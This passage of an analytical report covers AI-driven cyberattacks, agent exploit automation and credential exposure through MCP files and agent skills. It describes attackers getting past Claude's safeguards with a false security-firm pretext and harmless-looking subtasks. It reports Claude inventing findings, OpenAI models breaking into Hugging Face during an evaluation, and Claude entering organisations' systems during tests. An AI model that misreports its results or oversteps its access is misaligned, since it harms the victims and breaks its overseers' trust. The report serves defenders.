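OpenAI can put safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra because users reach the model through OpenAI's servers. It could not do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open-weight and closed models for the research organisation Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on their index in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most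 of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could match it by about June 2027. This projection is rough because the lag was measured on an index and may differ for a particular task, but defenders probably have months rather than years to prepare.

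### Whether restricting the tools would help

A tester and an attacker can run the same scanner on the same MCP server and get the same report. They differ in whether they have the server owner's permission and in what they do with the result, but software can't reliably check a user's intent.

A general restriction on these tools would therefore burden defenders, who are more likely to obey it, while attackers could keep using copies they already have. Restrictions on AI models have already hindered defenders. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because guardrails prevented US models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

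Restricting access by user is more promising. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity. It also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the test requests still got through, and a patient attacker can try many times.

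Such controls only work while the developer runs the model. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits. Z.ai has acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 after releasing the weights. Restrictions on the strongest closed models can therefore give defenders roughly as much time as the lag that Lee and Barry measured, but they can't keep the capability from attackers permanently.

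### Whether cheaper discovery favours defenders

These tools may favour defenders because defenders can search first. Larkfield's engineers can examine their own code before releasing it, with full access to the source and without having to avoid detection. They also do not need a working exploit. Cheap discovery should help small organisations most, since few could afford to pay specialists for weeks of testing.

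Some defenders already use models to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai offers maintainers of open-source software a scan of their code by one of its models. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which UK government teams used frontier models to search public government code for unknown flaws. It also warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. A maintainer who receives fifty reports still has to work out which are real, repair the code without breaking it, and persuade users to update.

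Attackers benefit from that delay because a published fix can reveal the flaw it removes, and anyone who has not yet installed it remains exposed. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. The same method should work on an MCP server whose developers publish their fixes openly, although Ament and colleagues did not test one.

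People who respond to attacks disagree about how much of this has reached criminals. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*, reports a warning from Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks that attackers are already using AI to move faster than modern defences can handle. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, is more sceptical. He agrees that attackers use AI for phishing and some parts of their operations, but he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. He argues that attackers have little reason to search for new flaws because ones several years old still work well enough.

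In October, the month after Sanabria wrote, there was a wave of critical disclosures, including one affecting the code-hosting software GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also notes that a growing number of people are working on fixes. A disclosure means that someone found and reported a flaw, so the wave is better evidence of faster discovery than of more successful attacks. Sanabria's point about old flaws still applies. If attackers mostly use flaws that already have a fix, slow updating is a bigger problem than fast discovery.

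For tool integrations, whether easier discovery of vulnerabilities favours attackers or defenders probably depends on who has to install the fix. PluginLab ran its service centrally, so one repair could protect everyone who used it. Easier discovery favours the defender in such a case, provided the company searches its own code and acts on what it finds. When thousands of companies have downloaded an MCP server, each of them has to install the update, and some will not know that they run the server. If its developer has abandoned it, there may be no update. Easier discovery is likely to favour attackers in this case, at least until companies update much faster, and campaigns that exploit one flaw across many targets make the delay more harmful.

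Larkfield can move towards the safer case by removing servers it doesn't use, choosing ones with active maintainers and installing updates within days. If an attacker has already used a flaw to copy the keys stored on a server, Larkfield will also have to replace those keys, because the update won't make them safe again.

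## Exploit automation, from scripts to agents

Slow updates are most dangerous when one attacker can reach every company that has fallen behind. Exploit automation makes this possible by using software to try known or newly found vulnerabilities on many targets with little or no human direction. The practice is much older than language models. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* quotes Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, describing scripts as a long-standing "staple" of attackers' operations. GTIG adds that groups are increasingly upgrading them into systems that make decisions without human oversight.

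### Four degrees of automation

Suppose an old version of an MCP server has a flaw that lets anyone read the files on its machine, and Larkfield still runs that version. An attacker could automate the attack to different degrees:

- **A script for one flaw.** The attacker writes a short program that finds servers of this version, sends each one the same requests and saves the replies. The script removes the labour of repetition, so the ten-thousandth server costs almost nothing. It fails on any server whose setup its author did not expect.
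- **A framework holding many exploits.** Metasploit, an open-source framework that dates from 2003, is the best-known example. Contributors write exploits in a common format, and a user picks one and supplies an address. This removes the cost of writing the exploit. The user still has to know which one fits Larkfield's server and what to do with the files.
- **A model that advises a human.** The attacker asks a chatbot why an exploit failed, or has it write the next script. This removes some of the learning and debugging. The person still carries out each step, so the number of companies that one attacker can handle at once doesn't grow much.
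- **Agents that choose targets and steps.** The attacker only states a goal, such as collecting cloud credentials. The agents look for servers, pick an exploit, try something else when it fails, and recognise that one of Larkfield's files contains a database key. This removes most of the human attention that each target used to need. It adds a bill for running the model, and errors that nobody may notice.

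The degrees mix in practice, since an agent can run a script or a framework just as a person can.

The savings matter because they change which companies are worth attacking. An attacker profits from a target, on average, when

p × V > c + F/N

where p is the chance of success, V is what the access is worth, c is the cost of trying one more target, and F is the one-time cost of preparation, which the attacker spreads over N targets. Scripts reduce c, but only when the targets are nearly identical. Frameworks and advice from a model mainly reduce F. Agents reduce c even when every target is set up differently.

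Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield's customer records are worth $2,000 to a thief and an attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the expected return is $100. A specialist whose day's work on the attempt costs $800 would lose money on average. An agent that costs $20 to run would make a profit on average if preparation added less than $80 per target. Larkfield may have been safe until now mostly because attacking it would not cover a specialist's pay, and cheap agents can remove that protection even if no attacker learns a new technique. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the AISI test cost $168, which would be too much here, but many small companies are much easier to attack than the test network.

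### From advice to delegation

In early 2025, attackers used models mostly for advice. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes state-sponsored groups that asked models to troubleshoot code, research vulnerabilities and help develop tools. The groups mostly failed to get around the models' safeguards or to gain new offensive capabilities.

Advice from AI models has since become more useful to attackers, who can now get help writing exploits that a framework of old ones could not supply. Google reported in May 2026 that a group it calls UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, as a pretext for getting help with vulnerability research. In the same report, Google confirmed for the first time that criminals had written a functioning zero-day exploit with AI's help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

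The best-documented early case of delegation to an agent is the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had thwarted the campaign, which it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated mostly by AI (Smith, 2025).

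According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude reached ordinary open-source testing tools through MCP servers, so the attackers had built their own tool integration. Claude mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code and collected credentials.

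The credentials then gave access to further systems. Anthropic's report, as quoted by the security vendor Cofide, describes Claude systematically testing authentication against internal APIs, databases, stores of packaged software and logging systems, and mapping who had access to what. At Larkfield, such testing would reveal that the repository token opens every repository the engineer can open. An agent can try every combination, including those a person might skip because the work is tedious.

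Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and which data to take. If the percentage measures working time, the operators did between a tenth and a fifth of what they would otherwise have done, so the same staff could have run five to ten times as many intrusions. This is an upper estimate because it ignores the time spent building the framework. The percentage also doesn't show that the operators were dispensable, since picking the right target may contribute more than scanning it.

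Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

I would not expect that obstacle to last.

An agent can detect a false credential by trying it, and the AISI results suggest that models have become far more reliable since 2025. Checking whether a stolen document is valuable is harder to automate, so people may keep that job for longer.

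Some descriptions of the campaign exaggerate its speed. Apostol writes in *The Rise of Autonomous Cyber Operations* that the agent compressed a weeks-long process into "mere seconds". That may be true of single steps, but the whole campaign had to wait for people to approve its main stages.

### The six-hour campaign

The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", covers a faster operation from the second quarter of the year. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated it. The attack went roughly as follows:

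1. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure.
2. The attacker assembled a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. Text files prepared in advance served as playbooks for the scanning and harvesting.
3. The agents ran the scans and collected credentials. When something failed, they worked out why and carried on without an operator.
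4. The agents also rotated the internet addresses that the scans came from. These addresses belonged to the first victim, so the traffic looked legitimate.

The operation stole thousands of third-party credentials. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attacker used the system to plan, build and run the campaign in under six hours. The first break-in seems to have come earlier, so the whole intrusion probably took longer. Six hours is still remarkably short, because building the tools used to take much of an attacker's time.

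The agents chose many of the steps, but a person had already decided much of what they should do and set it out in the playbooks. The campaign therefore falls between a framework and fully independent agents. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers considered it significant for its speed and independence, and saw no new hacking technique in it.

GTIG also wrote of "a transition from passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting", a line that Mitchell quotes. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and tokens, generally from the computer it infects, while agents can search many systems for credentials. Scanning and harvesting are both old, so the two statements are compatible if what changed is how criminals organise the search.

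A count of stolen credentials is a poor guide to how many still work. GTIG found a different attacker's server running a platform called Recon. The platform later had a dashboard that could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. CyberInsider presents this as a separate discovery, so these secrets are not part of the six-hour haul. Thieves can use validation to learn which keys are worth using, though the tests can leave traces.

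GTIG had not seen any attacker run a pipeline that finds zero-days and exploits them against real targets from start to finish. Some attackers had tried and failed to automate less than that. One China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an agent that would observe, reason about and scan a target. SiliconANGLE reports that the group only attempted to build the framework, and that Google disabled the assets involved.

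### Where the agents do their reasoning

Attackers who use a commercial model give its provider a chance to catch them. Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the prompts passed through its service. An attacker can avoid this by running the agents on a model that no provider monitors.

In June 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attack pipeline that used an exposed model server for its reasoning, meaning a computer that runs a language model and accepts requests from the internet without adequate protection. An attacker who finds one can use somebody else's hardware to decide what to do next. This reduces c in the formula above and leaves commercial providers with no account to ban, but the attack loses its model if the owner closes the server.

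The espionage group UNC6508 appears to have found another way to keep its model use private. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects the group of running an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had compromised. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so attackers who choose them for privacy get weaker reasoning, though that may not matter much for scanning and routine troubleshooting.

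A company that leaves a model server open can therefore contribute to an attack on someone else, even if the server holds no customer data or keys.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Authorised testers have used agents to attack Anthropic, a company that takes security seriously, although the testers and Anthropic disagree about the result. Cathedral, a US startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, ran the test under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes Cathedral's disclosure of 26 October 2026. The agents got into internal business systems in under 12 hours by exploiting third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about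 Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, which held some business contact details of customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. It said that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights, and that Anthropic's own monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting.

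The dispute is mostly about what the test meant and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral argues in its draft report that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that defences have fallen badly behind new attack methods. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

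The accounts also give different impressions of how hard the job was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools. Both claims could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful part and leave out the earlier failures. In that case, the test is evidence that Anthropic's own software held up better than its suppliers' software.

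Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem, that third-party applications connected to company systems are a risk everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view seems the most reasonable, because reading salary records and internal messages is serious even if the model weights were never in danger.

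Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether stolen tokens, coding errors or bad settings caused most of the damage. The case still matters for tool integrations because a flaw in any outside service that Larkfield's assistant uses could expose data, even if Larkfield's own code had none.

Cathedral's staff chose Anthropic as the target, and GTG-1002's operators also chose theirs. Accidents in testing give better evidence of agents finding targets without instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone rogue during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and two of them said they had not noticed.

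### Speed, scale and new kinds of attack

Automated attacks were fast long before agents. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a tiny program that exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software, infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet in about ten minutes, much faster than any agent in the cases above. But Slammer did the same thing to every server, and it could not have read a settings file, recognised a key and worked out which service the key opened. Agents can do this kind of work, which used to need a person's judgement, with some of a script's speed.

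The individual steps have changed much less. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* finds that the steps closely followed established intrusion methods but at unprecedented speed, and that basic defences such as stronger identity controls and reduced exposure remain effective. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents in 2026 in which AI systems attacked others or escaped containment, and traces the attacks to weak credentials and badly configured logins. Tenable sells a product that looks for such weaknesses, so its emphasis on them is unsurprising, but its findings agree with those of GTIG and CISA.

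AI's contribution to the general acceleration is harder to determine. Google's *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, reports that the mean time attackers take to exploit vulnerabilities has fallen. Better scripts, faster sharing of exploits and more zero-days could all shorten that average without agents. The six-hour campaign is only one case, but it is more direct evidence because investigators could see which parts ran without an operator.

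Google's warnings about attackers' use of agents grew stronger during the autumn. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". A companion post, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes a Google security product, so its language may be somewhat exaggerated. Even so, attackers' use of agents had evidently spread since September, and the limits that GTIG described then may already be out of date.

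Perhaps the strongest case for a new kind of attack is an end-to-end pipeline in which agents find an unknown flaw and exploit it against real targets without human direction. GTIG had not yet seen one in September, but the AISI and Firefox tests showed that the separate abilities exist. An attacker who combined them would no longer depend on companies being slow to update, because there would be no update to install.

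For now, agents mainly change the speed and scale of attacks, and their ability to adapt during an attack matters less. Speed and scale are already a problem for a small company. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that criminals will "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". If a six-hour campaign against Larkfield began at eleven in the evening, it would be over before anyone came in to read the first alert.

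## Credentials left exposed in code, configuration files and skills

A credential is exposed when it is stored where people who shouldn't have it can read it. Attackers can then collect it without breaking into the company. Suppose a Larkfield engineer uploads the assistant's settings to a public GitHub repository to show a friend how the database tool works, and forgets that the file contains the database key. Anyone who opens the file can now read every customer record.

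Theft differs from exposure because the thief has to act against the owner, for example by infecting a laptop with malware that copies its keys. Larkfield might notice the malware, but it probably wouldn't notice a stranger reading a file on GitHub, because the stranger never touches Larkfield's systems. Larkfield can still find the exposed key itself by running the same search an attacker would. An exposed key may sit for years without anybody misusing it, so the number of exposed credentials doesn't show how many break-ins have happened.

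A private repository hides a key from the public, but everyone with access can still read it. According to *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain a secret. Developers may be less careful with code they think outsiders will never see. At Larkfield, a thief with the assistant's repository token could read all of this code.

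### Why tool integrations produce so much exposure

A developer who connects an agent to five services may have five secrets to store. According to GitGuardian, many such secrets are in plain text on the computers where the agents run, in settings files, command histories and MCP configuration files. Plain text is convenient because the agent can start its tools without asking anyone for a password.

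Developers also tend to share configuration files. A colleague who wants the same tools will ask for a copy, and a developer who uploads a whole project folder can easily include the file by accident. GitGuardian notes that the setup steps in popular MCP guides often include putting API keys directly into configuration files or commands, so a beginner who follows them exactly can make a key public with one careless upload.

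AI coding assistants may add to the problem. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports GitGuardian's finding that commits (saved sets of changes to code) co-authored by AI assistants leaked secrets twice as often in 2025. This doesn't prove the assistants caused the leaks, since people who rely on them may have less experience or work on new projects that use more keys.

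### How many exposed credentials still work

The main counts of exposed credentials come from GitGuardian and its competitor Truffle Security, which published *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). Both companies profit from concern about leaks, but they also have the tools to measure them.

| Measured by | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitGuardian | New secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025 | About 28.65 million |
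| GitGuardian | Credentials for AI services exposed in public code during 2025 | 1.27 million, up 81% |
| GitGuardian | Unique secrets in public MCP configuration files | 24,008, of which 2,117 were valid |
| Truffle Security | Credentials in 224 million public repositories that still worked in July 2026 | 543,699 |

The first figure is much larger than the last mainly because GitGuardian counted every secret that developers added in a year, whether or not it still worked, while Truffle Security counted only secrets that the issuing service accepted when tested. The smaller figure is therefore a better measure of present danger.

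The count is probably still too low. Truffle Security searched a snapshot of public code that others had assembled for training language models, and the snapshot contains only the current version of each repository's main branch. Older versions and side branches can also hold secrets.

The age of the working credentials is more worrying than their number. The median one had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dates from 2009. GitGuardian similarly found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitHub's push protection now blocks uploads that contain a recognisable key. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which credentials in recognised formats reach public code. However, push protection does not recognise the format of 51.8% of the working credentials, and it does not affect keys that are already public.

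The MCP figure is small by comparison, but it is the most direct measure of exposed credentials for tool integrations. Most of the working keys in those files are probably static (unchanged until somebody replaces them), because a short-lived token would have expired. The count doesn't measure what share of MCP servers rely on static keys, since one file can hold keys for several servers and many developers never publish their files. Many of the 1.27 million credentials for AI services probably only give access to a model, so they are useful mainly for LLMjacking.

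### The agent skills study

Developers publish skills on purpose, for strangers to install, so a secret in a skill may spread further than one in a configuration file. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, carried out the first large study of this. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills, on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022 from its 170,226 skills. They narrowed the sample in four steps:

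1. **Keyword search.** They looked for words and key formats associated with nine types of credential, and found at least one in 8,679 skills.
2. **Static analysis.** In the code, they checked whether a credential reached a function that prints text, writes a file or sends data over the network. In the written instructions, they looked for credential words close to verbs such as "send" or "log", and for phrases typical of prompt injection. This left 3,156 skills.
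3. **Test runs.** They ran each remaining skill in an isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent. They supplied fake credentials with a unique marker for each skill, so that they could trace any leak to its source. Each skill ran three times normally and three times with hostile text in the content it processed. Suspicious signs appeared in 1,427 skills.
4. **Manual review.** Three researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They judged 907 benign, because the skill openly needed to send the credential, 437 vulnerable through negligence and 83 malicious.

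The 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 issues. If the same rate holds for the whole marketplace, about 5,200 of its skills were affected. The real number could be higher because the static analysis could fail to trace a secret once the code copied it to another variable. Rates on other marketplaces may differ.

Chen and colleagues sorted the issues into ten patterns:

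| Pattern | Cause | What the skill or its developer does | Issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information exposure | Negligence | Prints a credential in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Negligence | Includes a credential in the code, documentation or settings | 249 |
| Insecure storage | Negligence | Passes a credential in a command or web address that other programs may see | 110 |
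| Artifact leakage | Negligence | Leaves a credential in a temporary file, cache or command history | 5 |
| Remote exploitation | Malice | Runs an attacker's code or opens a back door | 176 |
| Defense evasion | Malice | Disguises harmful code, for example by encoding it | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Malice | Takes keys from the computer or tricks the user into giving them | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | Malice | Records keystrokes or sends data to an attacker | 12 |
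| Resource hijacking | Malice | Mines cryptocurrency on the user's computer | 4 |
| Persistence | Malice | Keeps the attacker's access open | 1 |

The negligent patterns leave credentials exposed, while the malicious ones are attacks on whoever installs the skill. Some of the malicious issues, such as cryptocurrency mining, do not leak credentials, so 1,708 somewhat overstates the number of leaks.

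Information exposure makes up 73.5% of the 1,371 negligence issues, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. Chen and colleagues trace it mainly to debug logging. A developer testing a skill adds a line that prints the token, to check that the login works, and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the screen of whoever ran it, but agent software treats what a skill prints as a tool result and adds it to the model's input. Someone who can add text to that input may then be able to extract the token. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token, and the researchers confirmed the leak in their tests.

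Hardcoded credentials are easier to exploit because an outsider only has to read the code. The developer of one web-scraping skill had left a session cookie in it, so every copy of the skill sent that cookie with its requests. About 72% of the hardcoded cases showed signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the clean skills had AI assistance.

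Chen and colleagues also argue that 76.3% of the affected skills (397 of 520) can only be detected by analysing the code and the written instructions together, but their own filtering results suggest otherwise. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates triggered both the code check and the text check, so at least 286 of those 397 skills must have been selected for testing by one check alone. Understanding many of the leaks probably required reading both parts, but ordinary code scanning should be able to flag a good number of them.

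The study describes 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable during normal execution, without special privileges. The other 54 had hardcoded secrets that anyone could read in the source but that did not leak when the skill ran. "Normal execution" is a loose description, because in 237 of the skills the leak depended on hostile text in something the skill read, such as a web page. An attacker would first have to get the agent to read that text. The remaining 283 showed signs of leaking in at least two of their three ordinary runs, which is a more cautious estimate of how many leak without an attack.

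### ARTEX and the application secrets

Attackers can also use agents to look for exposed secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used the ARTEX framework to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that users connect ARTEX to an outside provider's language model and give it a goal in ordinary language. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' servers that researchers examined. These models showed no visible guardrails when the attacker presented the work as penetration testing.

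Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, summarises the fastest case:

1. The agent searched public GitHub and found an application's secret.
2. It signed in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as that application.
3. It began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers store their keys and passwords. A batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and the agent succeeded with the correct one about 28 seconds later.

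The agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching. A vault can hold credentials for many other systems, so one exposed secret can quickly lead to dozens more.

The campaign affected several organisations. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October Microsoft saw sign-ins to customers' tenants from a single internet address, using application credentials that were still valid. A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. In one case the attackers stole credentials, took data from key vaults and storage accounts, and used the victim's AI services.

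A thief who steals an application secret can sign in as the program itself, rather than as a single employee whose password was stolen. According to *A Quiet Shift in How Access Is Leaked*, a blog post by the security company CYPFER, anyone with the secret and two identifying numbers gets the application's permissions, which can include directory information and messaging. The sign-in normally requires no second factor, because no person is there to supply one.

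What a thief could do with the application's secret depends largely on the type of permission the assistant has. If an administrator at Larkfield had allowed the assistant to read all staff mail in its own name, the secret would be enough to read everyone's mail. If the assistant could only act for salespeople who had signed in, the thief would usually also need one of their tokens.

Changing employees' passwords does not lock out an attacker who signs in as an application. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a group that took over user accounts, then tried to add its own credentials to an application's identity so that it could keep its access if it lost the accounts. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions. An attacker who finds an application's working secret on GitHub can sign in without taking over any user accounts.

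A single application secret can also give attackers access to many companies, far more than an ordinary employee's password would. Fernando (2026) explains in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* that most software vendors connect to their customers through one application, with one credential shared across all of them. In October 2026, attackers used the credential of one such application, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, to sign in to customers' tenants. Robinson (2026), in *Principal Problems*, reports that they reached more than 100 tenants, and Fernando cites 173 confirmed by the security company Huntress. The FBI links the compromise to ARTEX and counts more than 2,250, which may include tenants the attackers could have entered but did not.

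Companies can register GitHub applications that act on their repositories, and each application proves its identity with a private key. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 such leaked keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

Searching for exposed credentials does not require specialised software. GitGuardian catalogued about 45 agentic attack frameworks, including variants, and only four had a secret scanner connected to the agent. Its researchers then tested a version of ARTEX without a scanner on a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials, some in old commits and side branches. According to the Help Net Security article, the general ability to run commands and read web pages is enough.

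According to the same article, the main change is in the time between a leak and its first abuse. The five-minute case is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the five minutes were counted from when the agent began searching, not from when the secret became public. Truffle Security's figures suggest that many owners have had years to act. For the many old secrets still exposed, the bigger change is probably that searching now takes so little effort that somebody can try them all.

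### Why deleting the secret is not enough

Suppose Larkfield's engineer notices the mistake and deletes the database key from the public file. The page now looks clean, but the key still opens the database, and copies of it can survive in several places:

- **Earlier versions.** Git, the software that tracks changes in most repositories, keeps the old versions of each file, and anyone who can read the repository can usually retrieve them. CYPFER adds that the commit that removes a secret can draw attention to it, because it shows exactly which line the developer wanted to hide.
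- **Forks.** A fork is a copy of a repository under somebody else's control. Changes to the original do not reach it unless its owner brings them in.
- **Archives and datasets.** The snapshot that Truffle Security searched stopped collecting code in August 2025. The company tested the credentials eleven months later, so a developer who had deleted a key in the meantime would still have been at risk.
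- **Private copies.** Anyone who downloaded the file still has it, and the owner may have no way to find out who did.

Forks are a particular problem for skills because developers often share skills by copying whole repositories. Chen and colleagues reported all 520 affected skills to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours and permanently removed the 83 malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but credentials they had removed from the original repositories remained in more than 50 independent forks. Harmful code spread the same way. The researchers traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names, so a search for the name of a reported skill would have missed most of the copies.

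The developer of ARTEX made the original repository unavailable on 8 October 2026, after reports of abuse, but according to the FBI the framework remains available through forks and archived copies. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

Revoking an exposed key disables every copy of it, but nobody can switch off the copies of ARTEX. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the developers who removed a key also revoked it. A developer who only deletes the key from the file may be worse off than one who does nothing, because they no longer see it there and may forget that it still works.

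## Credentials stolen by malware, poisoned packages and session theft

Attackers can also steal credentials that Larkfield has never exposed. The thief copies the credential and leaves the original in place. Everything keeps working, so the owner has no obvious reason to replace it. Attackers use three main routes:

- **Infostealers** on a user's computer mostly yield passwords and session cookies, plus some API keys.
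- **Poisoned packages** are software with hidden malicious code that developers install themselves. They run on developers' computers and on servers, so they yield cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials that belong to programs.
- **Session theft** means taking the proof that somebody has already logged in, usually a cookie. It yields an open account.

The routes overlap, since an infostealer is one common way to steal a session. An attacker can also steal one with a fake login page that passes everything on to the real page.

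### The trade in stolen logins

Criminals rarely aim an infostealer at one person. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of general-purpose malware that usually arrives with an unofficial download or a malicious app. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game. The malware's operators bundle the data from each computer into a "log" and sell the logs in bulk. Buyers use software to pick out the accounts they want, such as those for AI services.

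The identity company Okta studied a batch of logs that a seller gave away on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. It covered 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta searched it for the session tokens of companies that offer AI services, and these are some of the results:

| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired | Computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
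| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Notion | 90 | 79 (88%) | 86 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 (50%) | 26 |

Okta found AI-related tokens on most of the infected computers, but only because it counted Google's general login token, which gives access to Gmail and Drive as well as Google's AI services. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the computers. Okta used expiry dates to judge whether tokens still worked, but some unexpired ones may have stopped working because the user had logged out.

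A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief doesn't need to decrypt a token to use it and can send it back to the service as it is.

The batch contained only 24 working API keys for AI services, perhaps because few of the victims were developers. That number may grow, since Okta reports that newer infostealers look specifically for keys in the formats used by Anthropic and OpenAI, and for the settings files of AI tools. Such a search could also find the plain-text MCP configuration files that GitGuardian warned about.

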